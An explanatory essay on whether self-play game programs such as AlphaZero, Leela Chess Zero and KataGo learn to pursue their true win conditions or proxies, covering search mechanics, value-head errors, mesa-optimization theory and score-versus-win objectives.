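# How faithfully superhuman game-playing programs took in their win conditions

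## What would it mean for a game-playing program to take in its win condition?

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are programs that play board games better than any human. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go; Leela Chess Zero plays chess; and KataGo plays Go. All three learned by self-play, which means they trained on games they played against themselves. Their developers coded in the rules and a training procedure but supplied no human games to copy.

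Every game these programs play has a win condition, a rule that determines from a finished game who won, lost or drew. Objectives this exact are rare in machine learning. A few lines of code can check for checkmate, but for most of what people want from a machine, they have to use a stand-in, such as a human judge's rating. Game-playing programs are therefore a fairly clean test of whether training on a goal produces a program that pursues the goal everywhere, or only in positions like those in its training. Winning nearly every game doesn't show that a program has taken in the win condition, because it could do that by pursuing something that is only correlated with winning.

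### Chess and Go in brief

A player wins a chess game by checkmate. When an enemy piece attacks a king, the king is in check and its owner must end the attack on the next move. If no legal move does that, the position is checkmate and the owner has lost. Nothing else on the board counts, so a player who is a queen and two rooks ahead still loses if checkmated. The game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check (stalemate), if the same position comes up three times, or if fifty moves go by without a capture or a pawn move.

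In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but they are removed from the board if they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group. A player may also pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is the number of points on the board that their stones occupy or surround, and the empty points they surround are their territory. The second player also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The player with the higher score wins, regardless of the margin.

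*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how people usually score a finished game of Go. The players agree which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if play went on, and remove them before counting. Programs that play millions of games against themselves can't settle each one by agreement, so they use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board mechanically, with almost no allowance for dead stones.

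### The three programs

DeepMind, Google's AI company, developed AlphaZero after a series of Go programs. The first, AlphaGo, beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Experts in computer games had expected that level of play to take at least ten more years, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero as a single method for several games. The best chess programs at the time, including Stockfish, scored positions by hand-picked features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero used none of these features. It started from random play, overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, and won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match.

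Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of this approach for chess, with several later improvements, as Monroe and Chalmers explain in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Anyone can download and study its network, so much of the research on what such networks contain uses Leela. Its recent networks are transformers, the design that language models also use, but they process the board's 64 squares instead of words. The network Jenner and colleagues examined in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. According to *Chessformer* (2026), versions of Leela with a newer transformer outperformed fields that included Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

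David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo to match AlphaZero's results in Go with much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a main run of 4.2 million games, which took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. By the end, KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after using about a fiftieth of the computation. ELF OpenGo had won all twenty of its games against four top-30 professionals. Later KataGo networks had far more training, and Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as the target of their attack as the strongest publicly available Go program.

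All three programs have two main parts, a neural network and a tree search (Monte Carlo tree search). The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head predicts the result of the game from the current position. The search uses the network's guidance to explore future positions and carries their values back to the current one. Here, "the network" means the trained part alone, and "the whole program" means the network together with the search and the coded rules. Some findings hold for only one of the two.

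### One round of training

Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nearly random. Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs a search. Each pass of the search starts at the current position and follows possible moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the value of every position along the path. AlphaZero made 800 passes for each move in training. The usual measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions the search examines before a move.

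At every step down the tree the search has to choose which move to follow. Wu gives the formula that KataGo uses, and AlphaZero's search weighs the same quantities. The search follows the move $m$ with the highest score, where

$$\text{score}(m) = q_m + k\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_m}$$

Here $q_m$ is the average value found so far below the move, $p_m$ is the policy head's probability for it, $n_m$ is the number of visits it has had, $n$ is the total for all the moves available at that point, and $k$ is a constant (1.1 in KataGo) that balances the two terms. A move with no good results yet can still score high if the policy head gives it a high probability and it has had few visits. As its visits increase, the second term shrinks and the score depends mainly on the values found below the move, so even a move with a high policy probability stops getting visits if it keeps leading to bad positions.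 In self-play the program then picks its move mostly in proportion to the visits, with some random noise so that the games vary.

When the game is over, the rule code scores it. The result $z$ is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the side of the player to move. Every stored position now carries two labels: the result $z$, and the list $\pi$ of the shares of visits that the search gave to each move. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move and 200 to another, $\pi$ is 0.75 for the first, 0.25 for the second and zero for the rest. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ a little at a time to reduce this loss, as Silver and colleagues define it:

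$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error between the value head's prediction $v$ and the actual result. A prediction of 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 if the player goes on to win and 2.25 if the player loses. Over many games, the prediction that minimizes this error is the average result. If players win 60% of the games that pass through a certain sort of position, draw 30% and lose 10%, the best prediction is 0.5.

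The second term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities $p$ match the visit shares $\pi$. In effect, it trains the policy head to predict, without searching, the visit shares that a search of 800 visits would produce. The last term penalizes large parameters, with weight $c$, which is a standard way to guard against fitting the training games too closely.

The updated network then plays the next games. Search makes its moves somewhat better than the policy head's first guesses, so the network always has slightly better play to learn from. For chess, AlphaZero's training took nine hours, 44 million games and 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each.

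The result $z$ appears only in the first term of the loss. Nothing in the policy term mentions winning. The win condition affects the policy head at second hand, because the values guide the search and the search's visits are what the policy head has to match. (Whether a program trained in this way can be said to optimize its reward is a matter of dispute.)

KataGo learned from more than wins and losses. Wu points out that the result provides only one noisy bit for a whole game, and that a network that lost because it misjudged one corner has to learn which one. He therefore had KataGo's network also predict who would own each point at the end and what the final score would be. In shorter test runs without these two targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo's coded objective was never winning alone, because its search also gives some weight to the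 margin of victory.

### Where the win condition enters

AlphaZero's code applies the written rule outside the network. Silver and colleagues say that the program has "perfect knowledge of the game rules", and that the code uses this knowledge to work out which position follows from a move, decide when a game is over, and score it.

The rule then affects training through the label $z$. The network gets a position and a number, but no explanation of why the game was given that number. Over millions of games, the parameters come to reflect whatever regularities connect positions with results.

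The win condition also enters the program through the search, and more directly. When the search reaches a finished position, such as a checkmate three moves ahead, it uses the true result from the rule code instead of the value head's estimate. The whole program can therefore work from the win condition itself near the end of a game. Far from the end, hardly any line the search explores reaches a finished position, so nearly all the values it averages are the network's predictions. A network that plays without search has no access to the rule.

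The network's inputs contain some facts that matter to the rules. AlphaZero's include how often the position has occurred and how many moves have passed without progress. KataGo's include the komi and which version of the rules is in force. But the network receives these facts only as numbers. KataGo's komi is one value in a list of ten, and the network can learn how it affects who wins only through training.

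Even the training label differs slightly from the written rule. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes two shortcuts used when AlphaZero was retrained for study. Games stopped at 512 single moves; in the original AlphaZero, games that reached the maximum length counted as draws. In 80% of games, the program also resigned if its own value estimate gave it an expected score of 5% or less. It never resigned in the other 20%. A resigned game ends without checkmate, so its label depends on the program's estimate that it was losing. That estimate is presumably right nearly every time, but the training games contain fewer checkmates and fewer hopeless positions than a reader of the rules would expect.

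Wu had KataGo play every game to the end, partly because this gives "cleaner and less biased training targets". But to save time, the program searched less once a game looked decided and kept as few as one in ten of the most lopsided positions for training.

What the network can learn about winning therefore depends on its training distribution, the range of positions that self-play produced. Wu widened KataGo's so that the network would train on positions that good play never reaches. Board sizes ran from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19, komi varied (wildly in 5% of games), another 5% of games gave Black free extra moves, and some games branched off into moves that a strong player would reject. The network still trained on only a sample of positions, determined by how KataGo itself played and which variations Wu thought of.

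### Three standards of faithfulness

The easiest standard to meet is correct play in ordinary games. Nobody knows perfect play for chess or full-board Go, so "correct" has to mean something like keeping the wins and draws that a much deeper search would have kept. Match results are the natural evidence, and AlphaZero's 100 games against Stockfish without a loss are strong evidence. Regular losses to ordinary opponents would count against a program, as would frequent blunders that deeper search exposes.

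But match results can't show whether a program pursues winning or a good proxy for it. A proxy is something that usually goes with winning but isn't the same thing, such as having more pieces in chess or more territory midway through a game of Go. In ordinary games, a program that pursued a close enough proxy would choose nearly the same moves as one that pursued the win, and its record would be nearly as good.

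A much harder standard is correct play in kinds of position that self-play never produced. The kind of position has to be new, because games of chess and Go rarely repeat and almost every individual position after the opening is new anyway. Researchers can compose unfamiliar kinds of position by hand or train an opponent to steer the game into them. Good play across many of them would be evidence in the program's favour, but only provisional evidence, because the search may have missed positions that the program plays badly. Such positions are easy to miss, as KataGo shows. Professionals and amateurs had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did.

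The best evidence against a program on this standard is a loss to an opponent that is weak by every other measure. Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Human amateurs beat this program, so it must have won by exploiting something particular to KataGo rather than by being better at Go. This counts heavily against KataGo, especially because its training was unusually varied.

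The last standard is whether the network contains a representation of winning that guides its choice of moves. The network must represent winning in a weak sense, because training pushes the value head to predict the result, but that representation may not guide its moves. The policy head shares lower layers with the value head but does not receive the value head's output, so a network could hold a good estimate of who is winning and choose its moves on some other basis.

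Researchers look for such a representation with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the network's internal activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes measure correlation and do not establish cause. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the activations that seem to carry the information and checking whether the network's top-ranked move changes too.

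Evidence that a network has the information it needs to choose the right move but plays another would count against the claim that the program took in its win condition. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected thousands of chess puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. In 97.0% of them, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's chosen move. The puzzles were selected because the network fails on them, so this figure doesn't measure how often it fails in general. It does show that the value head can rate one move higher while the policy head picks another.

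There are other ways a program can meet one of these standards and fail another. Some chess programs use an endgame tablebase, a precomputed table of the best move in every position with six or so pieces. The table is always right about these positions, however strange they are, so it would pass any test of play within its range. But it would fail the last standard, because no learned idea of winning guides its moves. Conversely, a network might represent winning accurately and use that representation to choose its moves, but still lose in unfamiliar positions because it misreads them.

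A program can fail in two different ways. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. In a capability failure, its goal is unchanged, but it lacks the skill or knowledge to reach it. A lost game looks the same on the scoresheet in either case, so telling them apart takes further evidence.

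## Which part of the program pursues the win: the search or the trained network?

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's tree search and its rule code, while training produced its network. When the program wins, the search could be working from the rules or following the network's predictions of who will win. The rules and the predictions give different results whenever the predictions are wrong. How much the search and the network each contribute depends on how often the search reaches the end of a game.

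### One pass of the search

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) divides each pass of AlphaZero's search into steps. The search first selects a path by PUCT ("predictor plus upper confidence bound for trees"), the formula that adds a bonus to the average value found below each move. It then adds the new position at the end of the path to the tree and evaluates that position with the value head or, if the game is over, with the rule code. Finally, it backs the value up the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

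The bonus depends on the move's prior, the probability that the policy head gives it. Until the search visits a move, the move's value is 0, the same as a draw.

### A checkmate that the network underrates

Suppose that one move in a chess position gives checkmate at once, but the policy head gives it a prior of only 0.05. A quiet move, which neither captures nor checks, has a prior of 0.90, and the search keeps finding a value of 0.6 below it. The other legal moves share the remaining 0.05 so thinly that they never matter. Let the constant that weights the bonus be 1.5. After $n$ visits, all of them to the quiet move, the scores are

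$$\text{quiet} = 0.6 + 1.5 \times 0.90 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n} \qquad\qquad \text{mate} = 0 + 1.5 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{n}$$

After 25 visits, the quiet move scores 0.86 and the unvisited mate scores 0.38. The quiet move's bonus shrinks as its visits increase, while the mate's bonus keeps growing. After 97 visits, the quiet move scores 0.736 and the mate 0.739, so the search tries the mate on the next pass. The rule code returns a win, the mate's score rises to 1.37, and the search chooses the mate on every remaining pass. Of the 800 passes, 97 go to the quiet move and 703 to the mate.

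The written rule therefore leads the program to play the mate, although its network alone would almost certainly have played the quiet move. If this happens in a training game, the rule also begins to correct the network, because the visit counts train the policy head towards a probability of 0.88 for the mate instead of 0.05.

This depends on the numbers. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the search first tries the mate after about 1,776 visits, more than twice the number of passes AlphaZero made for each move in training. (Random noise in self-play can bring a neglected move forward, and in matches the program searches much more.)

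A longer mate is harder to find. Suppose the same move, again with a prior of 0.05, starts a forced mate in three, and the value head rates every position on the way at only 0.2. The search still first tries the move after 97 visits, but gets back 0.2 instead of 1. The move then scores 0.57 against the quiet move's 0.74, so the search goes back to the quiet move. In 800 passes the winning move gets four visits. Each pass adds one position, so four visits can reach no further than the fourth half-move. Checkmate comes on the fifth, so the search never reaches it and the program plays the quiet move.

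If the value head had rated all of those positions at 0.95, the search would have switched to the winning move before it reached the checkmate. So the search corrects the network's choice of move only when it reaches the end of the game or a position the network already rates correctly.

### Branwen and Turner on AlphaZero's target

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagree about whether a program built this way aims to win. Their dispute is about reward, the number that scores outcomes in reinforcement learning. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game.

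Turner (2024) argued in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that reward is a tool for controlling how strongly training updates a network, and that trained systems do not seek it. He based this on the equations of PPO, a widely used training method, in which the reward roughly sets the size of the update for each recorded action. AlphaZero instead trains its value head to predict the game's result and its policy head to match how often the search visited each move. The argument from PPO therefore doesn't settle AlphaZero's case, which Turner and Branwen debated separately in the comments on two LessWrong posts.

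Branwen's argument rests on the search. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, a post about how AI systems might come to care about outcomes beyond their training episodes, he describes AlphaZero as planning over a simulator of Go, out to finished games, with a hard-coded reward for winning. He adds elsewhere that tree search is asymptotically optimal, meaning that with enough passes it explores every line to the end and the true results override the network's errors. A search with no network, which scored positions by playing random moves until the game ended, would also converge on perfect play. On this view, the network is only a cache that stores answers so the search doesn't have to recompute them, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.

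Turner would agree that reward was the program's target if most of the program's power came from searching on the reward itself. But in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he replies that AlphaZero learns an evaluator for positions and then runs its search on that evaluator. He thinks such a system might be pursuing a "historical reinforcement correlate, like winning or capturing pieces", rather than the reward.

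The mate in one supports Branwen. The network's preference was wrong, but the search reached a finished game, and the hard-wired result decided the move. The mate in three supports Turner, because every number the search averaged came from the value head. More passes would eventually find that mate too, since the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing. But asymptotic optimality applies only to unlimited search, and no computer can search chess or Go to the end from an early position. The cache comparison also fails, because a cache returns exactly what the function would have computed, whereas the value head returns a prediction fitted to self-play games, which may be wrong in positions unlike those games.

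Turner's argument also has gaps. He doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from searching through to real results, and the share must change during a game, because the search often reaches finished games near the end but hardly ever in the opening. His list of things the program might pursue instead of reward also includes winning, so someone could accept everything he says about the reward signal and still hold that AlphaZero plays to win.

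Branwen is more convincing about where the value estimates come from. The network started with random parameters, so everything it predicts about winning comes from the results of finished games. That explains why the estimates are usually good, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is right. Another commenter on Turner's post describes programs like AlphaGo as hybrids, in which learned heuristics guide a search that maximizes reward directly, and those heuristics are themselves learned from the search's output. This seems the best description of the worked example, except that the search maximizes the real result only where it can reach the end of the game.

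### What the policy head adds

The worked example also shows how much depends on the prior, which is not an estimate of winning. In *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, faul sname (2023) found this puzzling. AlphaGo already had a value network that estimated the chance of winning and a search that explored the consequences of moves, so in principle it could have picked whichever move led to the best estimate. Yet it played much better with a policy network, which faul sname calls an "adaptation executor" because it matches patterns and doesn't try to achieve anything.

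Commenters on *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* said that the policy network guides the search. One cited a position in which the network gave the eventual best move a probability of about 35%. A blind guess among 361 points would give it 0.3%, so the network would speed up the search about 120 times. The same commenter later noted that the real gain was smaller, because AlphaGo without its policy network had used a simpler guide. Another pointed out that the move most worth examining isn't always the one that looks most likely to win. Some kinds of move usually fail but occasionally turn out to be very good, and a network that can recognize such moves should direct the search to them even if it can't distinguish the good ones.

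The policy head can therefore make the program miss a win that both the value head and the rules would have scored as a win. In the first example, an 800-pass search never tries the mating move if its prior is 0.01.

faul sname's own favourite explanation, which the post holds only loosely, was that the search exploits errors in the value network. In a lost position, moves that hide the loss from the value network would get higher ratings than moves that offer a real chance. The post doesn't test this, but the underlying problem is general. A search that picks the highest of many imperfect estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so searching more on a faulty value head doesn't always help unless the search gets past the faulty positions.

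### Perfect play with a faulty value head

Grupen and colleagues measured how wrong a network can be while the whole program plays perfectly. They trained small programs using AlphaZero's method on tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-4 board, and Connect Four, with 25 or 50 search passes per move. All three games are solved, so the researchers could compare the value head's predictions with the true result under perfect play.

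The researchers checked every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe. The program quickly learned to play optimally, but its value head sometimes confidently predicted a loss for a player who had a winning move. The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and true values, on a scale from 0 to 4. About 4% of positions had an error above 3. Errors were largest in positions rarely or never visited in training, and the average generalization error was 1.44. Always predicting a draw would have been more accurate, because the error for any position would have been at most 1.

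The network was large enough to do well, but its training distribution caused large errors. These almost disappeared when the researchers started training games from random legal positions, so that the program trained on all of them many times. The search hid the errors in play, presumably because a game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves and even 25 passes of the search often reach the end.

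The researchers also measured how far the program's moves contradict its values. From the value head's rating $v(s_a)$ of the position after each legal move $a$, they computed the move probabilities that the values alone would imply, and compared them with the probabilities $\pi_p$ that came out of the search:

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}} \qquad\qquad D = \sum_a \pi_p(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(a)}{\pi_v(a)}$$

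The divergence $D$, which Grupen and colleagues call policy-value misalignment, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It can also be above 0 when the policy and value head agree. In a position with one winning move and three losing ones, a value head might correctly rate the winning move +1 and the others −1. The formula then gives the winning move a probability of only 0.71, so a program that always plays it gets a misalignment of 0.34. This may partly explain why the version trained from random positions had nearly perfect values but still scored high on misalignment. Grupen and colleagues take that score as evidence that a value head can be accurate and still be inconsistent with the policy.

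AlphaZero's loss has separate terms for policy and value, and neither requires the two to agree. VISA-VIS, the proposed remedy, changes training in two ways. First, the program sometimes chooses its self-play move from the value-based probabilities $\pi_v$ instead of the search's. Second, it adds a transformed copy of each position to the training data. It rotates the board, mirrors it or swaps the players' pieces, and keeps the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS cut the share of positions with an error above 3 to 0.6% and the average generalization error to 0.64.

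The larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers had a trained program play itself 100,000 times while forcing it to make the move it rated least likely, and collected the endgame positions where the value error was above 1.

| Game | Positions collected | Average value error: AlphaZero | Average value error: VISA-VIS | Misalignment: AlphaZero | Misalignment: VISA-VIS |
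|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The researchers chose these positions because AlphaZero made errors in them, so the averages don't show how common such errors are, and the comparison somewhat favours VISA-VIS. Even so, VISA-VIS does worse on these positions than answering "draw" every time would. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same experiments, compares the policy networks with the search switched off. The VISA-VIS network plays much better than AlphaZero's, but still not optimally.

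The percentages can't be applied to chess or Go, where the networks are far larger and nobody knows the true value of most positions. But the experiments do show that a program can have a perfect playing record even when its value head is badly wrong outside its training distribution. In the tic-tac-toe example, the program chose the right move although the value head was wrong. In most of the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, by contrast, Leela's value head ranks the right move first and its policy head ranks another move first.

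### Optimizers that people write and optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

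Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible parameters for those that reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and whatever that search aims at is its mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, and it only has to produce good results in training, so it can differ from the objective that the programmers specified. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its training record would look the same whether it had learned to seek doors or red things.

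AlphaZero's tree search is an optimizer that people wrote. Hubinger and colleagues explain with a toy model why chess and Go seem to need search during play, whoever supplies it. Suppose that training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$, and training divides what is left among the situations. The total for each situation is

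$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the search done during play matters more. In chess and Go, $N$ is enormous. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well without a coded search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. A coded search makes learning one less useful, but not necessarily useless, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network. Look-ahead alone wouldn't make that network a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer must also search through alternatives and judge them by an explicit objective.

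Hubinger and colleagues also consider a design in which programmers write the search and the network supplies only the objective. AlphaZero is close to this. Its search is fixed code, but in positions where the game isn't over, it maximizes the value head's prediction. The program can therefore pursue something other than the win even if its network contains no search, because the coded search maximizes the estimate whether or not it is correct.

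## Do these programs play to win, or for something that usually goes with winning?

Ordinary games provide little evidence of whether a program's value head has learned to predict winning or a proxy such as territory or material, because both usually favour the same moves. Winning and the proxy favour different moves more often when a game is nearly decided. In Go, for example, the rules give no extra reward for winning by twenty points instead of ten, and no extra penalty for losing by more.

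### Points given away in won games

AlphaGo often gave away points in games that it was winning. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player, noticed this repeatedly in his video commentaries on AlphaGo's games against itself. The winning side might be 1.5 or 2.5 points ahead with twenty moves to go, then play slightly inferior moves until it won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Those moves never lost it the game. This is a commentator's impression, not a count, but *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) also cites endgame moves by AlphaGo that gave up points, and says that Leela Zero, an open-source Go program separate from Leela Chess Zero, does the same.

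The win-or-loss reward explains this. Suppose a program is ten points ahead near the end of a game and can win with either of two moves, one that keeps the whole lead and one that loses nine points of it. Training labels both resulting positions +1, so an accurate value head rates both close to +1. With the values nearly equal, the policy head's prior largely determines how the search divides its visits. According to KataGo's documentation, AlphaZero's search also tends to slightly strengthen any preference the policy head already has, even between moves of equal value. The program could therefore keep making wasteful moves in won positions.

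A program that sought territory for its own sake would have kept the points, since keeping them had no downside. A program playing to win might also give up points to make the win safer, but the moves Redmond noticed didn't seem to do that. They look like indifference to points, which a pure win-or-loss reward should produce once the result is settled.

This is good evidence about the whole program near the end of a game, where the search can use real results, but weaker evidence about the network, which could still overvalue territory earlier in the game.

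### Training on the score instead of the win

A player that never misjudged a position could maximize its margin and still win every winnable game, because every win has a larger margin than every loss. Maximizing the margin conflicts with maximizing the chance of winning only when the player is uncertain. Suppose one move certainly wins by half a point, while another wins by twenty half the time and otherwise loses by ten. The second move has an average margin of five points, so a player maximizing its expected margin would choose it and give up a certain win for a 50% chance of winning.

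Pasqualini and colleagues modified Leela Zero to learn from the score alone. Their program predicted the final margin on a 9-by-9 board, and its search maximized the expected margin instead of the chance of winning. They divided every score by 81, the number of intersections on the board, to keep it between −1 and 1. A one-point swing that changes the winner therefore moves the training target by only about 0.012, while a twenty-point swing that leaves the winner unchanged moves it by about 0.25. An ordinary win-or-loss target changes completely in the first case and not at all in the second.

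After 1.4 million self-play games, the program played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. It lost 14, although it had been clearly ahead in several. It used 400 visits per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five, which included its only win. It seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. In balanced positions, it repeatedly played to increase its margin when it could have won narrowly, and lost as a result.

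Pasqualini and colleagues also matched the score-trained program against networks from SAI, their own program, which learned from wins and losses. With both sides using 400 visits, it won 92.5% of its games against a SAI network with an Elo rating of about 2500, 48% against one rated 3000 and 15.5% against one rated 3500. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The network rated 3500 was much weaker than SAI's best.

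The program lost in the way one would expect if it played more for the margin than for the win. But this was a single training run that stopped improving early, so poor tuning may account for some of the weakness. The researchers also promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best one, so selection favoured winning even though the training target did not include it.

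The opposite result came from Carcassonne, a tile-laying game in which players collect points. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two tree searches that differed only in their reward. The search rewarded by score difference beat the search rewarded by win or loss 48–2 when it moved second and 45–4, with one draw, when it moved first. Each search ran only 400 simulations. The score-based search likely did better because so few simulations give a poor estimate of the chance of winning, while the score carries more information about which moves are better. KataGo's design relies partly on the same idea, that a proxy can guide a program toward winning better than its own estimate of the chance of winning when that estimate is still poor.

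### KataGo's mixed objective

KataGo's search maximizes the sum of a win-or-loss term and a smaller term for the margin. In the March 2019 version of his paper, Wu defines the utility of a game that ends with margin $x$ as

$$u(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The margin $x$ includes komi and is positive for a win, so the first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, $b$ is the board's side length, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and $c$ sets how much the score counts. The arctangent flattens far from $x_0$ and keeps the score term between $-c$ and $c$, however large the margin. A few extra points near the predicted margin therefore count for more than the same number on top of a huge lead.

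Suppose KataGo has to choose between two moves on a 19-by-19 board. Move A wins 99.9% of the time by half a point, and move B wins 99.0% of the time by twenty points. If, for simplicity, all losses are by half a point and $x_0$ is 10, the arctangent part averages −0.295 for A and 0.302 for B before it is multiplied by $c$.

| Objective | Move A | Move B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.998 | 0.980 | A |
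| Average margin only, in points | 0.50 | 19.80 | B |
| KataGo's utility with $c = 0.3$ | 0.909 | 1.071 | B |

Move A is ahead by 0.018 on the win-or-loss term, and move B is ahead by 0.597 on the score term before weighting. Move B rates higher overall once the score weight $c$ exceeds about 0.030, where $0.597c$ equals 0.018. This threshold would barely change even if B's rare losses were by sixty points, because the arctangent limits how much they can count.

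Wu's weights were well above this threshold. He started self-play with $c$ at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 and then 0.3 as training went on, and he used 0.25 in test matches against Leela Zero. With a weight of 0.3, KataGo would still choose move B if its chance of winning were only 92%. So the score term does more than break ties between equally safe wins. (A real choice like this must be rare, since a player twenty points ahead is usually safer than one ahead by half a point.)

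KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, uses a similar mixture. The weights are 1.0 for winning, 0.30 for a score term with a moving centre, and 0.10 for a static score term.

Wu included the score mostly for reasons to do with training. If a program may give up territory whenever the loss won't affect the result, its games are misleading training data about which territory is safe. In a strongly won or lost position, the win-or-loss term may also be about the same for every move, which gives the policy head little training signal. Wu adds that people who study games with KataGo want to see the sharpest play even after the result is settled.

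David Wu, KataGo's developer, tested the effect of the score term by removing it from a shorter training run. KataGo learned less efficiently, and the visit shares that the policy head was trained to match became noticeably more spread out. This supports the explanation of AlphaGo's wasted points, since a search that maximizes only its chance of winning should divide its visits more evenly when several moves win. But the measurement covered training positions in general, so it doesn't show how much of the spread came from decided games.

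Wu wrote KataGo's preference for larger margins into the search, and the policy head learned from the resulting visits. The preference is therefore not evidence that training gave KataGo the wrong goal.

Changing the komi can show whether a program plays to win or for territory. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with a komi of 7.5. A program that played only for territory would play the same way in both cases, while one that played to win should play safe in the first and take risks in the second. Wu says that KataGo, whose network takes komi as an input, plays well under a wide range of values. AlphaZero's network has no such input, so if the komi changed, its value head would still predict results under the old one. Only the coded rules that score finished games in the search could apply the new one.

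### Aimless play in won chess endgames

A similar problem arises in won chess endgames, even though chess has no final margin. A checkmate in five moves and a checkmate in fifty both score +1, so a reward based only on the result doesn't favor winning quickly or keeping extra pieces that the program can win without.

Leela's users have complained of this, though their evidence is anecdotal. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, one user reported that version 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish in the middle of the game and then gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames. It would "play fine" and win only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was close. In *Leela endgame training?*, another user described Leela playing aimlessly in a simple queen ending and taking as long as possible to win, even though it had access to endgame tablebases.

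The pattern with the fifty-move rule is what we would expect from a program that optimizes only for the result. Well before the limit, a wasted move still leaves the game won, so good and bad moves have almost equal values. As the limit approaches, wasted moves start to lead to draws, and the search can distinguish them from winning moves. In the meantime the program gives pieces away, which it wouldn't do if it pursued material for its own sake.

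Other explanations are less flattering. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, another user noted that a version of the chess program Komodo with the same kind of search played the same way, and that its developers blamed the combination of tree search and tablebases. A tablebase that labels every winning move simply as a win gives the search no basis for choosing among them. The network may also have had too little training on such endings. One bad game isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible. Whatever the cause, aimless play is risky, because each extra move gives an imperfect program another chance to make a mistake.

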